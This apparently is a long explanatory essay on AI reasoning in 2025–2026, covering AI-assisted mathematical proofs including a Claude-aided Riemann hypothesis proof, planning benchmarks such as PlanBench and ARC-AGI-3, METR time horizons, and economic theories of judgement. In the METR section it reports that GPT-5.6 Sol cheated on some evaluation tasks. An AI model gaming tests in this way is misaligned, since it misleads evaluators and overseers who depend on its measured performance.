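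Small slips can explain much of this. A model that gets each move right 99.9 percent of the time has a 36 percent chance of completing the ten-disc puzzle and practically no chance with fifteen discs, which take 32,767 moves. In November 2025 researchers at Cognizant, a technology company, had a model work on one move at a time and chose each move by a vote among several attempts. The system completed the 20-disc puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. But the researchers had supplied the method, so the system succeeded only at following a procedure. The Apple experiment was good evidence that the models of early 2025 were unreliable at long, exact procedures, but much weaker evidence that they couldn't reason, since most people would also make a mistake somewhere in a thousand moves.

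### May to September 2026

On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved the unit distance conjecture, proposed by the mathematician Paul Erdős in 1946. The conjecture concerns how many pairs of points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Four points at the corners of a unit square form four such pairs, but four points arranged as two unit equilateral triangles sharing a side form five. Erdős conjectured that, even in the best arrangements, the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than the number of points. The model found arrangements with more pairs than the conjecture allows. Understanding AI calls this the first time a language model had settled a somewhat famous problem. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, the mathematician Tim Gowers noted that the model had used difficult mathematics developed by people, but he thought no person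 should get credit for the solution itself.

In July the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that the company's best model had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old problem in algebraic geometry. By the end of August there were rumours that Anthropic was about to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million each since 2000. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports that OpenAI set a powerful model to work on a group of problems on 1 September, using millions of dollars' worth of computing, and announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem a week later. That problem concerns the equations for the flow of liquids and gases.

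Alpöge had been working on the same problem for a year with Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, and the two sides quarrelled over credit. In November Alpöge and Buckmaster published a stronger result. They showed that, according to the equations, a fluid that starts calm can reach infinite speed without any outside force.

### The approach to the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is about prime numbers, which become rarer as numbers get larger. Carl Friedrich Gauss noticed that near a large number *X*, about one number in log *X* is prime, where log is the natural logarithm. Near a million, that is about one in 14. Adding up these frequencies gives a close estimate of how many primes there are below a given number. There are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion, and the estimate is only 38,263 too high.

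In 1859 Bernhard Riemann linked the size of such errors to the zeta function:

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2<sup>*s*</sup> + 1/3<sup>*s*</sup> + 1/4<sup>*s*</sup> + …

Here *s* is a complex number, which has a real and an imaginary part. The sum converges only when the real part is greater than 1, but mathematicians have a standard way to extend the function to other values. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have a real part of ½, which places them on a vertical line called the critical line. If he was right, the error in the estimate for the primes up to *X* is never much more than the square root of *X*.

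In the summer of 2026 Anthropic asked Claude to settle the Riemann hypothesis, and Claude failed. According to Scientific American, it tried 650 ideas that didn't work, using 60 more copies of itself to check them. As a by-product, it proved that at least 67.2 percent of the zeros are on the critical line, up from the previous record of about 42 percent. James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, saw no way to prove the hypothesis with these methods. Ye (2026), in *Zeros of the Riemann Zeta Function on the Critical Line*, later proved the same result in another way by building on two older papers, and asked whether somebody could have combined them 26 years earlier. In this case at least, Claude seems to have found a result that people could have reached with tools they already had.

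On 6 October OpenAI released hundreds of results at once. Quanta Magazine counts 377 and Understanding AI counts 706. The most important was a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which says that all the zeros lie to the left of some vertical line where the real part is less than 1. This is weaker than Riemann's claim, but Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said that most of the consequences of the full hypothesis already follow from it. Quanta's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that the proof combined old concepts in a surprising way, though mathematicians had expected it to need new ones. Jonathan Keating, another Oxford mathematician, told the Hindustan Times that people had toyed with many of the ideas but perhaps lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to put them together.

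### The proof of 20 November

On 20 November 2026, Alpöge published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof also covers a large family of related functions. He posted a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean, but no ordinary paper. He joked that a written version came to more than 250,000 pages, and later apologised because many people had taken the figure seriously.

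The proof is modelled on an argument that Sergei Stepanov devised in 1969 for a simpler relative of the hypothesis, which involves counting the solutions of an equation. Stepanov's method is to build a polynomial that is zero at every solution. If the polynomial has degree 100, it has at most 100 zeros, so the equation has at most 100 solutions. If the polynomial is zero ten times over at each solution, as (*x* − 3)<sup>10</sup> is at 3, the equation has at most ten. Mathematicians call this repetition multiplicity, and they can find it by differentiating the polynomial. But there is no ordinary way to differentiate whole numbers, so it was unclear how to get multiplicity in a problem about primes.

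Alpöge and Claude imitated it with theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. They chained many lifts together, each doing the job of one more repeated zero. thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes Alpöge crediting Claude with suggesting how long the chain should be. The chain has about √*X* lifts for the primes up to *X*, or about a thousand for the primes up to a million. Alpöge thought this detail alone would astonish other mathematicians.

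*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into three stages:

1. The chains of theta lifts, along with other tools from modern number theory, show that certain weighted sums over the primes stay below a limit across long stretches of the number line.
2. A zero to the right of the critical line would be incompatible with that limit, so there are none.
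3. The zeros are arranged symmetrically about the critical line. If there are none to the right, there are none to the left either, so they must all be on it.

The first stage contains nearly all of the difficulty. Mathematicians already understood the methods used in the other two.

The organisations behind Lean and its main mathematical library certified the statement and the proof the next day. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that they used several independent checkers, including two that have been formally proved never to accept an incorrect proof. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes separate checks at the University of Waterloo. All 175,187 files compiled, a second kernel accepted the 1,484,729 declarations that the theorems depend on, and the proof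 used only Lean's three standard axioms. Gödel's theorem may put some mathematics beyond machines, but that does not include this problem.

On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Six kernels accepted it.

### Who did what

Alpöge chose the approach and directed the work towards a simpler problem he already understood, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*. Claude then "far outpaced" him and supplied several of the main steps. He admitted he was not yet an expert on those parts and that his summary of them might make no sense. He had wanted to solve the problem since childhood and had studied whatever might help with it. He has not published his prompts or said how much computing he used, so others cannot determine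 exactly what each contributed.

Quanta Magazine observes that this result, unlike other recent AI results, seems to have needed the expertise of the person guiding it. The mathematician Steven Strogatz compared Alpöge to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Clay Mathematics Institute has not decided whether to give him the prize, because it wrote the rules before AI could do such work.

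Hardly anyone expected a proof so soon. Expert forecasters had put the chance of another Millennium problem being solved by the end of the year at 10 percent. In October the mathematician Terence Tao suggested that people and machines might prove the Riemann hypothesis together by 2050. Just before the announcement, the forecast on Metaculus was 2035, although, as thezvi notes, many of the site's users don't update their forecasts often. Claude itself put the chance of a proof within the following 40 days at 0.05 percent. In December 2024, however, one man had bet at even odds that a proof would appear by the end of 2026, and he won $200.

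On the same day as Alpöge's announcement, a draft of a very different proof became public. Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, had worked on the proof, which ran to more than 900 pages, for almost 12 years without AI. His doctoral supervisor, Brian Conrad of Stanford, considered it credible and without major gaps, according to Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, which quotes the New York Times. Masullo said it was not fit to submit or circulate, and other mathematicians were still working through it. If it holds up, one very persistent person was able to prove the hypothesis without AI, though much more slowly.

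### Whether the proof involved theory building

The mathematician who commented on Newman's essay in Second Thoughts said that proving the Riemann hypothesis takes judgement, metacognition and insight. If so, November's proof suggests that Claude has at least some of these capacities. But the same reader also said that a machine might settle a great conjecture by something closer to brute force, as in chess. In that case the Riemann hypothesis would also fail as a test of strong AI, and observers would have repeated Hofstadter's mistake.

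The comparison with Deep Blue is weak. Deep Blue could rely on search because its formula could score any position in an instant. Lean can check a finished proof, but it can't measure how promising a half-finished one is, and there are far too many possible proofs to try them all. Claude and Alpöge must have been good at choosing what to try. That kind of choice directs other thinking and has no fixed method, so it counts as higher-order reasoning. By Alpöge's account, he made the most important choice, the approach, himself, and Claude did much of the choosing towards the end. The summer's 650 failed ideas are too few to resemble Deep Blue's search of 200 million positions a second, and human mathematicians have plenty of failed ideas too.

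It is harder to say whether the proof involved theory building, the invention of concepts that explain why results hold. The Hindustan Times gives the example of subtracting three from two, which a calculator couldn't do until somebody thought of negative numbers. Tao had said in March that proving the Riemann hypothesis would almost certainly take a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. After the proof appeared, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who helped to check it, said that mathematicians knew it was correct but didn't know what it was. Maynard thought it was too early to say how much of it was a conceptual breakthrough and how much relied on existing techniques. Keating's first impression was that its ingredients were completely different from those of the quasi-Riemann proof.

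Tao was more negative. *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*, in The New Indian Express, quotes him as saying that mathematicians had learned almost nothing from the work, which he compared to strip-mining a landscape. This is a fair complaint about what people had gained so far, but the proof could still contain an important new concept that nobody has yet found in the code.

Early attempts to explain the proof show how the hypothesis follows from the first stage of the argument, but they don't fully explain that stage, where a new concept would most likely be. Rubinstein's 265-page guide, written with the help of three AI systems, derives the hypothesis from one main inequality. It reduces that inequality to thirteen further claims but doesn't fully prove any of them. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026), a short derivation published on 2 December, also leaves out the main arithmetical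 bound.

The new part of that stage may be its use of a long chain of theta lifts as a substitute for multiplicity. Theta lifts and the other main tools already existed, and mathematicians had hoped for decades to carry an argument like Stepanov's over to the whole numbers. The use of the chain could turn out to be a clever trick that works once, or the first example of a general notion of multiplicity for whole numbers.

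Asvin G. distinguishes two kinds of concept. Some only help a solver choose among moves already available, as a chess player's sense of danger does. Others make new moves possible, and the best of these help with a whole family of problems. Colouring the chessboard is a small example. Writing while the Riemann hypothesis was still open, Asvin G. held that language models could only choose among available moves, because their concepts stay fixed while they work on a problem.

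The question should become answerable once mathematicians have rewritten the first stage in their own terms. If it needs a new definition that also makes other problems easier, the proof involved theory building. If every definition was already in print, the proof was an enormous synthesis, like the quasi-Riemann proof. Mathematicians might also invent the right concept themselves while simplifying the argument, in which case people would have built the theory after the machine proved the result. Alpöge seems to expect something like this, as he has said that the hypothesis "should be easy" and that most of his argument will probably turn out to be unnecessary.

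If the rewritten proof does contain a new concept, mathematicians would still need the record of Alpöge's conversations with Claude to tell whose concept it was. If they find that the proof only synthesizes existing ideas, that would not show that Claude can't reason, because most professional mathematicians reason well without ever introducing a concept that other people go on to use.

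## Planning: from stacking blocks to unfamiliar worlds

Planning means choosing a sequence of actions that should lead from the present state to a goal, and revising it as things change. Since about 1970, computers have been able to plan when a person gives them a complete description of the situation, but until 2026 they were very poor at planning in a world that nobody had described to them.

### Three blocks

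In a formal planning problem, a state is the set of facts that are true at one moment. The problem specifies the starting state, the facts that must be true at the end, and the available actions. Each action has preconditions, which are the facts that must be true before anyone can take it, and effects, which are the facts it makes true and the facts it makes false. An action is possible in a state *S* if *S* contains all of its preconditions. Taking it leads to a new state:

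*S*′ = (*S* without the facts the action makes false) + the facts it makes true

Planners avoid the technical frame problem by assuming that any fact an action isn't stated to change stays the same. A plan is a sequence of actions in which each action is possible when its turn comes and all the goal facts are true after the last one.

Suppose there are three toy blocks, A, B and C. C is on A, and A and B are on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. You can move one block at a time, and only if nothing is on top of it. You can put it on the table or on another block that has nothing on top. Moving C from A to the table, for example, requires that C is on A and that nothing is on C. The move makes it true that C is on the table and that nothing is on A, and false that C is on A.

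It is natural to deal with the two parts of the goal one at a time, but that works badly here. If you take C off A and put A on B, you can't put B on C without taking A off again. If you start by putting B on C, then A is at the bottom of the pile. The shortest plan has three moves:

1. Move C to the table.
2. Move B onto C.
3. Move A onto B.

The first move achieves neither part of the goal. Programs of the early 1970s that finished one part before starting the next couldn't find this plan. Researchers call the puzzle the Sussman anomaly, after Gerald Sussman, who wrote one of those programs.

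### What a planner does

Three blocks can be arranged in only 13 ways, so a program can try them all, but ten blocks can be arranged in 58,941,091. A classical planner, a program that searches for plans in problems like this one, therefore needs to estimate how far each state is from the goal. One common estimate comes from a simplified version of the problem in which no move undoes anything, so a block can be in its old place and its new one at once.

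The example has three possible first moves. Moving C to the table leaves two more moves in the simplified problem. Moving B onto C leaves three (B off C, C off A, and A onto B), and moving C onto B also leaves three. The planner therefore looks first at the state with C on the table, which is the correct choice. If a promising state turns out to be a dead end, the planner goes back to the next best one.

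Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson, who later proposed the employment test, published this way of describing actions in 1971. They used it for Shakey, a wheeled robot that pushed boxes around at the Stanford Research Institute. Researchers now usually write planning problems in a language called PDDL. One file describes the kinds of object and the actions in a domain, and another gives a task's starting state and goal.

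A single planner can direct lifts, lorries or planetary rovers if it has files describing the problem, so it is much more general than a chess program. But hardly anyone considered it strong AI, because a person has to write those files. The person who writes the file for stacking blocks has already decided that positions matter and colours don't, that a move never fails, and which tower to build. Those decisions make the problem well structured in Simon's sense, and the planner only has to search for a sequence of moves that builds the tower.

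### Language models as planners

In 2022 Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues at Arizona State University introduced PlanBench, a set of tests of whether language models can plan. Its best-known part has 600 problems about stacking a few blocks, and in 2023 GPT-4 solved about a third of them. The researchers also gave GPT-4 the same problems with misleading names. Picking up a block became "attack", taking one block off another became "feast", and a block on top of another "craved" it. The names make no difference to a classical planner, but GPT-4 solved fewer than 5 percent of the renamed problems.

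Kambhampati took the drop as evidence that the models were recalling plans from similar text rather than working them out from preconditions and effects. The drop is good evidence that GPT-4 relied on the ordinary meanings of words, but weaker evidence that it couldn't reason at all, because the new names would slow people down too. Still, a patient person working on paper could probably solve most of the problems.

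In 2024 Kambhampati argued that language models can't plan by themselves but can help with planning if something else checks their work. The model proposes a plan, a program checks it against the rules, and the model uses the resulting list of errors to try again. GPT-4 reached 82 percent on the ordinary problems within 15 rounds, but only about 10 percent on the renamed ones. In *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026), the model only translates a description in everyday language into PDDL, and a classical planner finds the plan.

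Later models did much better on their own. In September 2024 OpenAI's o1-preview, one of the first models trained to reason at length before answering, solved 97.8 percent of the ordinary problems and 52.8 percent of the renamed ones. But PlanBench's problems are small, with at most five blocks and solutions of at most 16 steps. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp set much harder problems in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025), with up to 477 blocks and some plans of more than 1,000 steps. They generated 45 new problems in each of eight domains, gave the models the PDDL files but no tools, and checked every plan with a program. Three classical planners had 30 minutes for each problem. The table compares the best of these planners with four of the language models.

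| System | Solved with ordinary names (of 360) | Solved with random names (of 360) |
|---|---|---|
| Scorpion Maidu, a classical planner | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |

Gemini's results varied considerably between domains. It solved 44 of the 45 problems about making sandwiches for children, while the classical planner solved 23. But it solved only 16 of the problems about directing rovers, while the planner solved 31.

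The random names were meaningless strings of characters. In four domains, Gemini often recognised the familiar puzzle from its structure alone, so it may have remembered something useful from its training. In the other four, it never recognised the puzzle, and the number of problems it solved fell by seven, from 141 with ordinary names to 134 with random ones. The total also fell by seven in the domains where it often recognised the puzzle, from 104 to 97. Recognising the puzzle therefore doesn't explain why it did so well.

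Kambhampati's claim that language models can't plan by themselves is no longer true of problems like these, but the claim that they need an outside checker has held up better. A classical planner produces only valid plans, whereas Gemini failed on 115 problems, and nobody could have been sure which ones without the checking program. Classical planners are also far cheaper to run and better at finding the shortest plan. In the block problems, Gemini often put every block on the table and built the towers from scratch, which always works but can waste moves.

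### A game without instructions

In March 2026 Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model that beat the classical planners, scored 0.4 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a planning test in which players aren't given the rules. The test is the third version of the puzzles Chollet designed to measure how efficiently a system learns. It consists of short video games on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells. The player presses one of a few keys or selects a cell, then sees what has changed. The games wait for the player, so quick reflexes don't help.

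According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the testers tell a model only that it is playing a game, that its goal is to win and how to submit a move. The games contain no words, numbers, recognisable pictures or conventions such as green for "go". They do rely on things that even small children understand, such as objects bumping into each other.

The test covers four abilities. In one of the games, the player has to copy a small picture using a container of paint:

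- **Exploration** is trying the keys to see what they do.
- **Modelling** is working out that one key turns the container and another pours the paint.
- **Goal-setting** is realising that the picture in the corner is the one to copy.
- **Planning and execution** is turning and pouring in the right order, and changing course if something unexpected happens.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished. Its claim that people can solve 100 percent of the games means that some people could finish each game, not that a typical person would finish them all. Of the 135 games, 110 are private. These are harder than the public ones and deliberately different from them.

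The score depends on how many actions a player needs. At the launch in March, the rule for each level was:

level score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)<sup>2</sup>, up to a maximum of 1

If the human standard is 10 actions and the AI takes 20, it scores (10/20)<sup>2</sup>, or 25 percent. If it takes 100, it scores 1 percent. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels the first is worth a fifteenth of the total and the last a third. In April the foundation raised the cap on the ratio to 1.15 to give some credit for beating the human standard, but a whole game still can't score above 100 percent.

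Squaring makes low scores look worse than a simple count of levels would. In *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, Alberto took a score of 7.8 percent to mean that a model had solved fewer than one game in ten. But a model that finished every level using 3.6 times as many actions as people would also get just under 8 percent, so the score alone doesn't show whether a model failed most levels or finished them slowly.

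### From below 1 percent to 100

At the launch, the best of the leading models scored 0.5 percent. That spring the foundation studied 160 attempts by two slightly newer models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which also scored below 1 percent. According to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*, the models often noticed what an action did but couldn't fit these observations together. In the painting game, Opus had found by its fourth step the key that turns the container, and by its sixth the key that pours. But it never worked out that it had to line up the container and then use the paint to reproduce the picture.

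The models also mistook the games for familiar ones. GPT-5.5 mistook a game about combinations of keys for Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, and wasted its moves as a result. Both errors are failures of modelling, and a system with the wrong model of how a game works can lose even if it plans perfectly.

Scores then rose very quickly.

| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Developer's own settings |
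|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% (reported by OpenAI) |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

The December figures come from results that the foundation released on the 4th and Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026*. Alberto had said in the summer that models would master the test by the end of the year if the trend continued, and Astra did so by September.

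The more successful models seem to have improved most at modelling how a game works. Opus 5 translated games into algebra and worked out equations for reflections by itself. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how Astra wrote a game's workings as logical rules and invented a shorthand to track the state and plan moves.

Other researchers had got earlier models to behave similarly by instructing them to. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, built a harness that has a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. With Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, it scored about 99 percent on the public games. That figure is flattering, because the public games are easier and because, when a game went badly, the researchers reran it with the stronger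 model and kept the better score. But the method is almost the same as classical planning, except that the model writes the file describing the world, which people had always had to do themselves.

Astra also beat the human standard for efficiency, using fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels. ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える* puts its average saving at 51.7 percent. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the test counts only moves in the game, so a model can reason for any length of time between them without hurting its score. The people received $5 for each game they finished and nothing extra for using fewer moves, so they had no financial reason to avoid pressing keys just to see what happened.

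### Why the harness matters

The foundation originally intended to publish official scores without any harness, since people who know the games can build useful strategies into one. Researchers at Duke University built a harness after studying three of the public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of another game, but left the score at 0 on yet another. A high score with such a harness partly measures the intelligence of the people who built it, which is also Chollet's objection to chess programs.

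A model needs some record of the game so far, so the testers have to decide what it can carry from one move to the next. With the standard harness, it keeps any notes it writes but loses the rest of its reasoning after each action. The other option, which the foundation calls a provider adapter, preserves the reasoning and condenses the older parts of a long game.

OpenAI objected to the standard setup in July. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the company ran GPT-5.6 Sol with both of these features and got 38.3 percent instead of 7.8. Chollet replied that companies could not use harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but could use general settings they offer to all their customers if they clearly reported the settings and the cost. He admitted that scores from different companies might then not be strictly comparable.

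This seems a sensible place to draw the line, because the people who took the test could remember what they had been thinking, and a model that can do the same is the better comparison. The standard harness is better for comparing different companies' models, and on that basis Fable 5.2 was ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra in December. Keeping the reasoning also saved money, because Astra finished the games in fewer moves. Its score of 99.9 percent with the reasoning kept cost about $19,000, while its 62.7 percent without it cost about $26,000.

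Alexis Fox, who led the Duke work, later won first prize with colleagues for a paper in the foundation's 2026 competition. Their approach gives a model a complete history of what it has seen and done, which it can search by writing code. The approach is not specific to these games, and the foundation had predicted in April that the most general ideas from harnesses would end up in the companies' own products.

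### Skill at these games, or at new ones

Anthropic released Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 had become public, so it could have trained the model on similar games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes some evidence that part of the model's gain was specific to the format. On Witness, Guanghan Ning's private set of interactive puzzles, Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 by much less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on one that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thought the results were consistent with training on games of this type, although his test couldn't show what Anthropic had trained the model on.

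Something similar had happened with the earlier versions of ARC, which used still pictures made of coloured squares, with each colour stored as a number. When the foundation tested Gemini 3, the model matched the numbers to the right colours in its reasoning, although nobody had told it which number stood for which colour or mentioned ARC. Its training data must have included a good deal of ARC material.

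None of this is evidence about Astra in particular. Practice on similar games is also unlikely to explain all of Astra's success, because the private games differ from the public ones and from each other. To count as new, a game had to need its own solution. As a rough test, the designers considered two games too alike if a single program could solve both and still be less than half as long as two separate programs.

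Mastering the benchmark doesn't prove AGI, partly because closed puzzles are limited, as ARC Prize itself pointed out, and partly because the games don't fully test what the foundation calls goal-setting. In each game, a designer has already decided what counts as winning, and the player has to find out what that is. This is harder than being told, and before 2026 machines could hardly do it. But no ARC game requires the player to choose a goal, as a traveller does when deciding where to go and whether the trip is worth the money.

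### Measuring work in hours

The median attempt at an ARC game took people 7.4 minutes. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures how they cope with longer work. It defines the length of a task as the time a skilled person needs for it, regardless of how long the model takes. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the three collections of tasks, which cover small jobs on a computer, software engineering and research on machine learning. The calculation works like this:

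1. Skilled people attempt the tasks. METR takes an average of the times of those who succeed.
2. The model attempts each task about eight times.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the length of the task.
4. The model's time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

The curve has the form

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>*b*</sup>)

where *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the time horizon, and *b* determines how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose *h* is eight hours and *b* is 1. The model succeeds at half of the eight-hour tasks, 80 percent of the two-hour tasks and 20 percent of the 32-hour tasks. An employer who needs work to be right four times out of five should therefore think of this as a two-hour model.

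Time horizons have grown from two seconds for GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, to about two hours for its o3 model and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026). The individual estimates are imprecise. For example, METR estimated the horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a plausible range of 75 minutes to nearly six hours.

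METR (2026) wrote that even its revised set had relatively few tasks that the latest models couldn't do. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, so estimates of long horizons rest on very little evidence. In June 2026 METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it cheated on some of the tasks. Its estimated horizon was about 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, about 71 hours if those attempts are left out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. METR did not consider any of these figures robust.

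Even the lowest of these figures is more than a full working day, which is strong evidence that models can now stay on track through a fairly long piece of work. But the tasks have clear goals and automatic scoring, so they leave out much of what makes an office project difficult. The people who set the standard times were also usually new to the code. Someone who had worked with it for a year would often be much faster, and a model's horizon would be shorter if measured against their times.

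### Where long projects go wrong

A small trial by the news site VentureBeat in November 2026 gives one example of tasks that the best models still fail. Playtech's *Un test de programare arată cât de mult plătesc companiile pentru AI* describes how the testers put five kinds of fault into a real program of about 8,400 lines and gave four models three attempts at each, with a limit of 70 steps per attempt. All four fixed the simple fault, where the cause was close to the symptom. Claude Fable 5.2 did best, succeeding in 10 of its 15 attempts.

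No model solved the hardest problem, in which two faults hid each other. Repairing one fault in such a problem may produce no visible improvement, so anyone who judges each repair by its immediate result is likely to undo a correct one. The three blocks pose a somewhat similar difficulty, because the right first move achieves neither part of the goal. But a planner with the blocks file can calculate that the move will help later, whereas here the agent has to discover that there are two faults before it can plan around them. The trial used one program and a fixed limit on steps, so it can't show how often this happens in practice. When the testers raised the limit to 100 steps, Claude Opus 5.5 went from nine successes to ten.

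Long projects can also go wrong after an agent has done everything it was told to do. According to the summary of METR's research on time horizons, human maintainers of software projects rejected about half of the AI-written changes that had passed the automatic tests of a well-known coding benchmark. Their reasons included poor quality and ignoring the project's conventions. It's much harder to write a test for whether the next programmer can understand the code than for whether the program produces the right answer.

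## Judgement: deciding what matters

A maintainer who rejects working code because the next programmer won't understand it is using judgement, but people use that word for at least three different abilities. A head teacher deciding whether to cancel a school trip because of a possible storm needs all three. She has to estimate how likely the storm is, decide how much a small risk of injury matters compared with disappointing forty children, and notice things that nobody has pointed out, such as that one family borrowed the money for the deposit.

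Judgement involves estimation, valuation and attention. Anyone can check an estimate, such as a weather forecast, against what later happens, but there are no reference answers for checking a valuation. Attention determines what gets estimated and valued.

### The umbrella

Suppose the chance of rain is 0.3 and carrying an umbrella is a nuisance that costs you 1. You are on your way to a job interview in your only suit, so getting wet would cost you 10. If you leave the umbrella at home, your expected cost is 0.3 × 10, which is 3, so you should take it. If you are only walking the dog in an old coat, getting wet costs 2. The expected cost is then 0.6, and you should leave the umbrella behind. The forecast is the same, but the best action changes. You should take the umbrella if

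chance of rain × cost of getting wet > cost of carrying it

The interview candidate should carry an umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above 10 percent, and the dog walker only when it is above 50 percent.

In *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, the economists Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019) base a theory of AI on the division between prediction and judgement. Prediction means using known information to generate new information, such as whether it will rain. Judgement means working out what each action would be worth in each situation, which takes time and effort. They argue that recent advances in AI were all advances in prediction, and they assume that only people can supply judgement.

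One of their examples is a bank that has to approve or refuse a credit card payment. If the bank knows whether the payment is honest or fraudulent, the decision is easy. If it isn't sure, it has to know how bad it is to offend an honest customer compared with paying a thief. Likewise, with a perfect forecast, the interview candidate and the dog walker would both carry an umbrella only on wet days, although they feel very differently about getting wet.

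In the economists' model, better prediction usually makes judgement more important. Suppose a tourist can spend Saturday in a museum, which is worth 6 to her, or climbing a hill. The weather is equally likely to be sunny or misty. She has never climbed a hill, and in each kind of weather she is equally likely to love the climb, which would be worth 10, or hate it, which would be worth 0.

- **Neither forecast nor judgement:** the hill is worth 5 on average, so she goes to the museum and gets 6.
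- **A perfect forecast only:** she knows that it will be misty, say, but the hill is still worth 5 on average. She gets 6 again.
- **Judgement only:** she works out how she would feel in each kind of weather. There is one chance in four that she would love the hill in both, and then she climbs it. Otherwise she goes to the museum. She gets 7 on average.
- **Both:** half the time she would love the hill in the weather that is coming, and she gets 8 on average.

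The forecast is worth nothing to her without judgement and 1 with it. It also saves her some thinking, because she doesn't have to imagine the mist if the day will be sunny. Access to predictions therefore tends to make judgement more valuable. The exception is a person who already judges very quickly and reliably. Without a forecast, she would think about both kinds of weather, so becoming quicker saves her time on both rather than just one. Better judgement therefore makes forecasts slightly less valuable to her.

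Agrawal and colleagues speculate that people would keep the decisions that are neither common nor very rare. In common situations, somebody has already worked out the best action, so a programmer can write it down. In very rare ones, nobody can do better than a standard response, which a machine can also apply. An insurer might automate claims for cracked windscreens and use a fixed procedure for meteorite damage, but ask a person to deal with a burst pipe in the house of somebody who is in hospital. Better prediction adds cases to this middle group, so people have to use their judgement more often. Programmers can then study and copy those decisions, so the extra work may not last.

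### If machines learn what people value

The assumption that only people can judge was more plausible in 2019 than it is now. A machine can infer how much people value things from their behaviour. If you carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 20 percent but not when it is 5 percent, getting wet must be between 5 and 20 times as bad for you as carrying it. Training on human ratings is also a rough way to teach a language model what people prefer. Valuation then becomes a matter of predicting, for example, what you would say a ruined suit was worth. A machine that did this well could supply both the predictions and the valuations needed for a decision, and a fall in the price of prediction would no longer make human judgement more valuable.

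Behaviour is an imperfect guide to what people value, since someone who keeps forgetting her umbrella will look like someone who doesn't mind the rain. People also disagree, and correctly predicting what each person values doesn't determine whose values should count. Sometimes a person has not yet formed a preference for a machine to predict. Someone deciding whether to have a child has no record of similar choices, and the decision may change what she cares about.

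The model leaves out attention. Someone has to decide that the calculation is about rain and umbrellas before anyone can do it. The best plan might be to take the bus, but improving the weather forecast will not add that option to the list.

### Weizenbaum's "ought"

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, thought that people should keep some decisions for themselves even if machines could make them. In 1966 he wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated conversation with simple tricks, and it worried him that its users believed it was intelligent. According to Just Tech's summary, his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason* distinguishes deciding, a calculation that somebody can program, from choosing, which is the product of judgement and can take account of things like emotion.

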